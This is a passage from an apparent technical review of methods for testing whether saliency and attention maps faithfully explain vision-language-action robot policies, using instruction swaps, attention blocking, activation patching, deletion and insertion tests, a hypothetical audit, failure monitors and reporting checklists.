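The instruction matters most on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. Without a usable instruction, a policy can pick the right task only about one time in ten, which fits the results for an empty instruction and a random sentence. In the other suites, the scene often shows which task is intended, and the robot often completes it regardless of the instruction. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

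Part of the drop in success probably occurs because the input is unfamiliar. On LIBERO-Object, success was 96.6% with random nouns and 64.9% with a random sentence, although neither named the right object. An empty instruction may also be unfamiliar, so the drop it causes can overstate how much the policy needs the information in the instruction.

The effect of removing the instruction also depends on the model. With an empty instruction on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.0% of trials, π0.5 in 31.6% and SmolVLA in none. Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene is ambiguous. That fits OpenVLA-OFT's result well but not SmolVLA's, because the scene identifies the task in LIBERO-Object.

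Studies of OpenVLA-OFT also conflict. Fei and colleagues write that removing the instruction significantly degraded performance only on the suite of long tasks, whereas Grant and colleagues found that the success rate on LIBERO-Goal dropped from 98% to 12%. The second result is more believable, because the LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene and the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart.

#### Asking for another object

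A policy that succeeds with random nouns in its instructions could be robust to odd wording or ignoring the nouns. Requesting a different object in the same scene can show which. *Encoded but Not in Control* did this in LIBERO-Object and with real robots, and recorded which object the arm committed to.

| Policy and setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
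| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Two policies that also learn to predict future video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, did no better and went for the original object in more than 96% of simulated trials.

The π0.5 result disagrees with *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, in which a new request on the same suite usually sent π0.5 to where the newly requested object had stood in training. The two studies may have used differently fine-tuned copies of the model. Whatever the reason, a tester can't assume that an instruction swap will have the same effect on one checkpoint as a paper reported for another.

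In the LIBERO-Object swaps, π0.5 failed on combinations of scene and request that were absent from its training. In LIBERO-Goal, where training pairs one scene with ten instructions, the same model does choose between them. The swap failures therefore don't show that π0.5 can't use language, and its LIBERO-Goal score doesn't show that it will follow a new request elsewhere.

### Instructions that reach the network but not the arm

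A new instruction can affect the network internally even when the action stays the same. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's hidden states) identified the requested object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Grant and colleagues likewise recovered the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every language-using model they tested. A probe only shows that the information is available, not that the policy uses it.

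Reading the action as it forms gives somewhat better evidence. *Encoded but Not in Control* applies the policy's final action readout to the hidden states of earlier layers. At layer $l$ and denoising step $s$, it compares the result for an altered instruction $q$ with the result for the original:

$$D_q^{(s,l)}=\frac{1}{d}\left\lVert \hat a_q^{(s,l)}-\hat a_{\mathrm{orig}}^{(s,l)}\right\rVert^2$$

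Here $\hat a$ is the provisional action and $d$ is the number of values in it. Random sentences generally changed the action most, followed by requests for another visible object, then nouns for absent objects. The differences tended to grow towards the end of denoising. The instruction therefore affects the action as it forms, but $D$ measures only the size of the change. Measuring how much of the change points towards the requested object would show whether the policy had started to follow the request.

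The same study estimates each input's share from the attention weights and the size of the values they multiply. Instruction tokens supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO, but only about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered success by about a third on RoboTwin's standard scenes, from 72.8% to 48.9%, and by only 15% in relative terms on LIBERO-10. Even this improved attention share is therefore a poor substitute for replacing the input and measuring the effect.

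### Blocking attention routes

*VLA-Trace* explains part of the mismatch by blocking attention routes in every layer, as *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did. The table shows π0.5's success rates over 200 episodes per suite.

| Blocked in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Action tokens attending to text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
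| Exchange between image and text | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Both of these | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
| Action tokens attending to the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 needs the instruction, but its success rate doesn't drop when the action tokens can't attend to the text. The rate falls to about one in ten when image and text tokens can't exchange information. The instruction must therefore reach the action mainly through the image tokens. An attention map would show this influence as attention to the image, so a viewer would attribute some of the instruction's importance to pixels.

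In OpenVLA, by contrast, blocking the action tokens' attention to the text reduced success to zero in all four suites, while blocking their attention to the image left it between 1% and 44%. Blocking the text also removes visual information, because OpenVLA's text tokens come after the image tokens and have already taken in information from them. It removes the fixed wording around the instruction too, so the drop to zero isn't clear evidence of heavy reliance on language. Success after an instruction swap would be a better measure of how much the wording matters.

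Even for π0.5, "text" includes more than the instruction. *VLA-Trace* reports that blocking only the instruction's tokens lowers performance by 1.3 points, apparently averaged over the four suites. Blocking all the text lowers it by about 14 points on average, with nearly all of the loss on LIBERO-10. Most of that loss therefore probably involves the markers around the instruction.

### Activation patching

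Blocking a route tests whether it is necessary, while activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another to test whether that state is enough to change the action.

Suppose a table holds a cup and a bowl. With the instruction "pick up the cup", the policy aims 4 cm to the left, and with "pick up the bowl" it aims 6 cm to the right. The tester stores the action tokens' states after layer 5 of the cup run. The tester then repeats the bowl run with the same image, robot state and noise, but replaces the action tokens' states after layer 5 with the stored ones and lets the later layers run as usual. If the policy now aims 1 cm to the right, the patch has shifted the action by 5 of the 10 cm that separate the two runs. Patching other layers and tokens shows where the choice of object enters the action. If patching the instruction tokens changes the action in early layers but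 not in late ones, the information has already passed to other tokens by the late layers.

Grant and colleagues extended this to whole episodes, recording a policy's states during one task and inserting them at every step while it attempted another. Excluding near-ties, π0.5's movement followed the recorded task in 99.6% of cases. For GR00T N1.5, the figure was 57.0% when they compared the directions of the actions, but 6.7% when they compared gripper velocities. On a real arm, they moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

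They conclude that the policy's motor programs are tied to fixed coordinates, but the design makes the π0.5 result almost inevitable. They overwrote every action token in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which leaves hardly any computation between the copied states and the motor command, so the arm largely repeated a recorded movement. Without the patch, the same real-world policy went to the moved object. The experiment shows that late states specify a particular movement, but it doesn't show that the intact policy ignores where objects are.

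Another of their patches is more informative about language. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of LIBERO-Goal trials. Inserting states recorded from its vision-language model with the correct instruction raised this to 80%. The LIBERO-Goal scene doesn't show which task to perform, so the patch must also have restored information from the instruction. The result is therefore weak evidence that vision dominates, although the paper treats the inserted states as states of the visual pathway.

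### When the gradient approximation fails

Patching every layer and token takes one prediction per location. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\Delta \mathcal M\approx\left(a_{\mathrm{clean}}-a_{\mathrm{corrupt}}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{a_{\mathrm{corrupt}}}\mathcal M$$

Here $a$ is the internal state with the correct or the altered instruction, and $\mathcal M$ is whatever the tester measures about the action. The formula assumes the effect grows linearly from one state to the other. If the policy keeps aiming at the bowl until the state is 60% of the way to its value in the cup run, then switches, the gradient at the start is zero, so the method misses a 10 cm effect.

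*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared the estimate with actual patching in the action modules of two policies. The study used 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO-10 and altered the instructions in five ways, from synonyms to an empty string. Across the layers and alterations checked, estimated and actual effects correlated at 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and at 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

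In π0.5, the gradient estimate was usually too small, especially in early layers, where more non-linear steps lie between the state and the action. The estimate was worst for reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, patching in the correct state reduced the policy's error considerably, while the gradient estimate was almost no change and sometimes a slight increase. Excluding the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251.

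This casts doubt on some of the study's conclusions. Wulff and Cangelosi report that π0.5 reacts more to changed verbs and GR00T N1.7 to changed nouns, but the π0.5 comparison relies mostly on estimates that failed the check. They also measure every action against the original demonstration, even after reversing "left" and "right" in the instruction. A larger error therefore shows that the instruction influenced the action, but not that the policy understood the instruction.

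The comparison covers internal states, not pixels, so it doesn't prove that gradient heat maps of π0.5 are wrong. But those maps rely on the same kind of local approximation, and a good result on GR00T N1.7 is not evidence that the approximation holds for π0.5. Before using gradients on a new policy, a tester can choose perhaps 20 regions or internal locations, replace each one, and check whether the measured effects match the gradient's predictions.

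### States the policy never produces

Unlike replacing an input, intervening inside the network can show how information reaches the action, as in the LIBERO-Goal result. But patching or blocking part of the network may put it in a state that no real input would produce, and that alone may change the action.

In the LIBERO-10 column of the table of blocked routes, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero. Also blocking the action tokens' attention to the text raised success to 71.5%, even though this removed another source of information. The policy evidently didn't need the exchange between image and text to complete most of these tasks. Success probably fell to zero because the action tokens were using text states formed without image information, which never occur in normal use.

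Patching therefore needs controls, as does filling in part of an image. One control is to copy a state from a run with a reworded instruction that leaves the action unchanged. This patch should not change the action either. Another is to make a random change of the same size as the patch, which measures the effect of disturbance alone. In Grant and colleagues' tests on the real arm, the patch produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random changes produced it in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23. The tester should also compare the later layers' states after patching with those from ordinary runs. If the patched states lie far outside the normal range, the instruction swap is the safer evidence.

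## Combining the tests and deciding what a map may be used for

The tester should run the tests roughly in order of the resources they need, starting with the least demanding, because an early test can often rule out a claim about a heat map and make the later ones unnecessary. When a claim fails a test, the tester should drop it or replace it with a narrower one.

| Test | Stop if | What a failure rules out | What a pass allows the tester to claim |
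|---|---|---|---|
| Input shares | Replacing all the images hardly moves the action | Any image map as an explanation of those frames | The images affect these actions |
| Randomisation | The action changes but the map doesn't | The map as evidence of what the policy learned | The map depends on the learned weights |
| Deletion and insertion, one fill | The map does no better than the control rankings | That the top regions are especially necessary (deletion) or sufficient (insertion) with this fill | With this fill, the map ranks regions better than the controls do |
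| Several fills | Fills that pass their own controls give different results | Any claim that doesn't name the fill | These regions affect the next action in frames like these |
| Scenes with a known cause | The map misses a planted cue, or highlights it when the policy ignores it | The method as a way to find cues of that kind | The method can find such a cue in such a policy |
| Closed-loop runs | Hiding the top regions lowers success no more than hiding control regions | That the task depends on those regions more than on others | The robot needs those regions for this task in these scenes |

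Failing a later test doesn't invalidate an earlier pass, so a saliency map that fails in closed-loop testing may still correctly identify which inputs affect the policy's next action.

### What the tests cost

At the 0.079 seconds per prediction that Zhang and colleagues measured for π0.5, one set of input replacements for 200 frames takes about two minutes. A deletion test on the same frames, with 20 steps, three fills and four rankings (the map and three controls), needs

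$$200\times20\times3\times4=48{,}000$$

predictions, which take about 63 minutes. Insertion takes as long again, and five noise draws bring the two tests to about 10.5 hours. Processing images in batches helps. At the speed of the batched predictions behind an ISS map, 48,000 predictions would take 41 minutes.

This budget includes only one random order per frame. That is enough for an average over 200 frames, but judging a single frame requires about 20 random orders.

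Randomisation is quick for attention maps, but the procedure described earlier takes 1.8 hours for ISS. Starting with 10 frames instead of 50 reduces this to about 22 minutes. The last two tests take far longer, because the planted-cue test requires fine-tuning two policies and the full closed-loop test requires about 1,600 episodes per task.

### A hypothetical audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has a flow-matching policy that picks up a red cup in a simulator, using one camera. The policy's occlusion maps, on a 10-by-10 grid, highlight the cup as the arm reaches for it. The team wants to publish the claim that the highest-ranked squares are necessary and sufficient for the predicted gripper position.

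The team picks 200 frames, 10 from each of 20 reaches, and sets a minimum effect of 1 cm. It also decides in advance that the map must beat a random order and a nearest-to-gripper order on both deletion and insertion.

Replacing the image moves the predicted position by at least 1 cm in 170 of the 200 frames. The other 30 come from the start of the reach, when the arm always rises in the same way, so the team excludes them from the averages and records their number. The map also passes the randomisation test. Two maps of the same frame made with different noise correlate at 0.91, but randomising the action head's weights moves the action by several centimetres and reduces the correlation with the original map to 0.18.

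The team then runs deletion and insertion with grey squares. Larger areas are better in both columns.

| Order of squares | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Cup first, then random | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Nearest to gripper first | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The map passes on deletion but fails on insertion, where it loses to the order that starts at the gripper.

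Redundancy could explain this. The policy may need both the cup and the arm's position, which it can get from either the gripper or the forearm. Covering one square at a time never hides both the gripper and the forearm, so the map gives them low scores. Deletion hides the cup first, so the action changes immediately. Insertion restores the cup first, but the action doesn't recover until some part of the arm is visible too.

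The fill could also be the cause. Insertion starts from an entirely grey image, and the policy may behave erratically until a large connected area is restored. The gripper order restores such an area early, while the map's order restores the cup and then scattered squares.

For each frame, the team restores the simulator state and shows the policy only selected items, replacing the rest of the image with either grey or a rendering of the empty tabletop. The results table lists how far each resulting action is from the original one.

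| Visible items | Rest grey | Rest empty table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 cm | 6.2 cm |
| Cup | 5.2 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Cup and bottle | 5.1 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Cup and gripper | 1.1 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Cup and forearm | 1.4 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Gripper and forearm | 5.5 cm | 5.6 cm |

Redundancy is a better explanation for the failure than the grey fill, because on the empty table the policy still needs the cup and either the gripper or the forearm. If the fill had caused the failure, the cup alone should have been enough there. Tests on the intact image confirm the redundancy. Hiding the gripper or the forearm alone moves the action by less than 0.5 cm, while hiding both moves it by 4.8 cm. *VLA-Trace* found a similar pattern in X-VLA's success rates.

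The team now scores the whole arm as one region. It tests the new maps on 200 frames from 20 other reaches, because the old frames suggested the change. The new maps beat the random and gripper orders on both tests with all three methods: grey, a strong blur and removal in the simulator.

On deletion, however, the method still only ties with deleting the cup first, so an outline of the cup would have done just as well. In the planted-card experiment, the card's share of the score is 0.78 for a policy that follows the card and 0.19 for one that ignores it. The method therefore distinguishes the two policies, which an outline of the cup could not do because it would be the same for both.

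Finally, the team runs 100 pairs of closed-loop episodes. The robot succeeds in 41% of runs with the cup hidden during the reach and in 83% with an equally large control region hidden. Only the control run succeeds in 44 pairs, and only the cup-hidden run succeeds in 2, so the difference is 42 percentage points with a standard error of 5.3.

#### The verdict

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful way to record such results. A language model drafts an explanation of a game-playing policy, then tests each claim by editing the game state and running the policy. It marks the claims as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive, and direct tests override saliency scores when the two conflict. An evaluator used the explanations to predict what the policy would do in edited states. The predictions were right 46% of the time with this checking and 18% of the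 time when the language model only reflected on its draft.

The audit corroborates the claim that the cup is necessary and refutes the claim that the original map's top squares are sufficient. Any claim about placing the cup is inconclusive because the team didn't test it. The team can publish that this checkpoint needs to see the cup and some part of its arm to aim the reach in this simulator, and can illustrate this with the revised maps.

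### Other disagreements

If a map passes the insertion test but fails the deletion test, the policy may be using another region in place of the top-ranked one, or the fill may not remove the useful information. Removing regions in pairs tests the first explanation, and removing the object in a simulator tests the second.

The deletion and insertion tests disagree in Kim and Park's closed-loop results, where removing one input block at a time nearly matched IMPACT-VLA on deletion but fell far behind on insertion. They also tried Shapley values that combine only the inputs within one phase and leave the other phases intact. This version scored 0.796 on deletion and 0.082 on insertion, closing about three quarters of the insertion gap. The confidence intervals are wide, but the simpler ranking probably fell behind largely because it missed how inputs work together or replace each other within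 a phase.

Merging the two tests into one score can hide a disagreement between them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area for image classifiers. For robot actions, where both areas should be large, the equivalent is their sum. In the audit's first comparison, the map would have scored 1.54 and the gripper order 1.56, and the team would have had no reason to look at the arm. The paper also fills pixels with zeros for deletion but with blur for insertion, so a disagreement between its two tests could come from the different fills. It's better to use the same fill for both.

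Two saliency methods may disagree because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output over the same regions, then comparing their replacement values and sampling error. An attention map averaged over a whole action chunk and an occlusion map of the chunk's first action would fail the first check.

### How much evidence each use needs

While debugging, a developer can take hypotheses from almost any map that depends on the policy's weights, because a wrong guess takes little work to test. If the map highlights a reflection on the table, the developer can test its effect by painting over it, which takes two predictions per noise draw. A wrong guess wastes a lot of work only if the developer skips that test and records 200 new demonstrations under different lighting.

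The evidence a published claim needs depends on its wording. A paper that only describes where attention weights fall needs to report the weights and the averaging method. A claim that the policy relies on a cup needs deletion and insertion tests with several fills, and a claim that the policy will follow the cup needs tests in scenes where the cup has moved. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues found that attention in π0.5 followed a moved object, but the arm usually went to the object's old position.

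Explaining an accident is harder, because averages over ordinary frames are weak evidence about one unusual event. Investigators need the logged images, instruction, robot state, checkpoint and noise seed, and should first check that the policy reproduces the logged action. They can then change only the suspected cause and rerun the episode. Suppose a robot hit a bottle and the map highlights a reflection. If the collision happens in 18 of 20 simulated reruns with the reflection and 3 of 20 without it, the reflection probably contributed. Investigators should test the instruction and the robot state in the same way, since an image map can't show whether either contributed. According to the paper that introduced ISS, its scores are approximate and don't certify a model's reasoning.

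### Using a map to stop a robot

Stopping a policy at runtime requires a signal that predicts failure early enough, but the signal doesn't have to explain the failure. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds a failure monitor from gradient-weighted attention. At each query, the monitor adds up the attention on each object and keeps the shares that fall on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper.

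The monitor compares these shares over time with those from a successful run. Successful runs differ in speed, so it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of one sequence to match another without changing their order. One score rises when attention departs from the successful pattern, and another stays high if the robot never completes the pattern. The robot stops if either score remains above its threshold for 3 seconds, not counting the first 2 seconds of the episode. Darwish and colleagues set the thresholds using only successful runs, aiming to stop at most 5% of them.

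They tested four policies on LIBERO-Goal with 130 reworded instructions each and a limit of 20 seconds per episode. They also applied the same rule to the robot's actions instead of the attention.

| Policy | Failures stopped, attention | Failures stopped, actions | Successes stopped, attention | Median stop, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 72% | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
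| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 80% | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 100% | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 100% | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

These are good results, but some are based on few failures. For π0.5, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is 74%. False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. If π0.5 failed in only 1% of runs and the rates in the table stayed the same, about four out of five stops would interrupt a run that would have succeeded.

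Darwish and colleagues don't claim that the false-alarm rate will hold for new episodes. They ran all the tests in simulation with fixed object positions. They also worked out the stopping times from recorded runs, so they didn't test what happens when a robot stops halfway through lifting something.

#### Prediction without faithfulness

The detection rates aren't evidence that the attention maps are faithful. The monitor compares two moments by adding up the absolute differences between their four attention shares. Swapping the gripper's share with the named objects' share in every run would make the maps wrong about where attention fell, but every comparison would give the same number and the robot would stop at the same times.

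A map can predict failure simply because the same cause produced both the failure and the unusual map. A reworded instruction may send the arm to the wrong object and also change the attention pattern, even if the highlighted regions had no influence on the movement. The Nuisance Mass Ratio could predict failure in the same way. Some failures can also be predicted from actions, without any map. Using attention caught ten more failures than using actions on OpenVLA and one more on OpenVLA-OFT, but one fewer on UniVLA.

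A faithful map can also be poor at detecting failures. In most of the failures that OGAM did not detect, the attention was on the right object but the robot physically missed it. If a policy depends on the cup but misjudges the grasp by a few millimetres, a faithful map will still highlight the cup.

A monitor based on saliency maps needs its detection and false-alarm rates measured on new episodes, and it should outperform a simpler alarm based on actions. If it also shows the operator a reason why the robot stopped, that reason needs the same evidence as any other explanation.

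### Using a map to train the policy

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, use heat maps to improve a policy. They first train π0.5 on 200 demonstrations per task. They then freeze it, hide image regions and measure how much its error increases:

$$r(S)=L(\text{images with region } S \text{ hidden})-L(\text{original images})$$

Here $L$ is the training loss for the demonstrated action. Zhu and colleagues mask whole camera views and blur blocks of four patches, then train a small network, the gaze head, to predict the relative scores from intact images. Finally, they train the policy further while penalising differences between its attention and the gaze head's map.

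On four real insertion and assembly tasks, success rose from 154 of 200 runs (77%) to 183 (91.5%). The share of the policy's attention inside hand-drawn boxes around the relevant regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. Without the scores from hidden regions, the gaze head's map was nearly uniform, and the policy succeeded in 37.5% of runs on two of the tasks, compared with 92.5% for the full method.

The higher success rate is good evidence for the training method but not for the faithfulness of the maps. Overlap with the boxes measures plausibility. The training also rewards the policy when its attention matches the gaze head's map, so a match between them is no longer independent evidence of what the policy's actions depend on. The gaze head learned from the policy before the final stage, so its map may no longer describe the finished policy.

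The method can also reinforce a shortcut. If the initial policy relies on the edge of the table, which predicts the demonstrated movement, hiding the edge increases its error. The gaze head then learns to highlight the edge, and the final stage teaches the policy to attend to it more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the initial policy's biases can survive the training.

The finished policy's maps therefore need testing on new episodes, with objects in new positions and with image changes that weren't used in training. Blur preserves colour, so a gaze head trained with blurred patches may fail to show that a policy relies on colour, and a deletion test with blur wouldn't show it either. Removing the object or swapping it for one of another colour could reveal that reliance. The existing tests under new conditions are too small to settle much. With extra LEGO bricks on the table, the new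 policy succeeded in 15 of 20 runs and the original in 13, and under strong lighting each succeeded in 11.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for saliency studies, including the output explained, the meaning of a missing input and the results of sanity checks. A saliency report for a robot policy should include at least the following.

- The policy, the exact checkpoint and its fine-tuning data. Related models can differ a lot. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues found that the words naming a moved object still drew attention to it in π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST.
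- The action quantity, including which actions in the chunk and which components it covers, its units and the formula for the action distance.
- The layer, the reason for choosing it, the grid size, and any smoothing, thresholding or rescaling of the colours.
- Every fill and control ranking, including fills that failed their own controls.
- The seeds for the policy's noise, the random masks and the simulator, and the number of draws.
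- The unit of analysis (frame, episode or task), the number of units and how the error bars account for related frames.
- Failed cases, including failed episodes, frames in which the image hardly mattered and tests that the map didn't pass.
- Example maps from frames chosen at random before anyone has seen the maps. If a map looks right in 30% of frames, six random examples will all look right less than once in 1,000 attempts, but anyone can find six good ones among 200.
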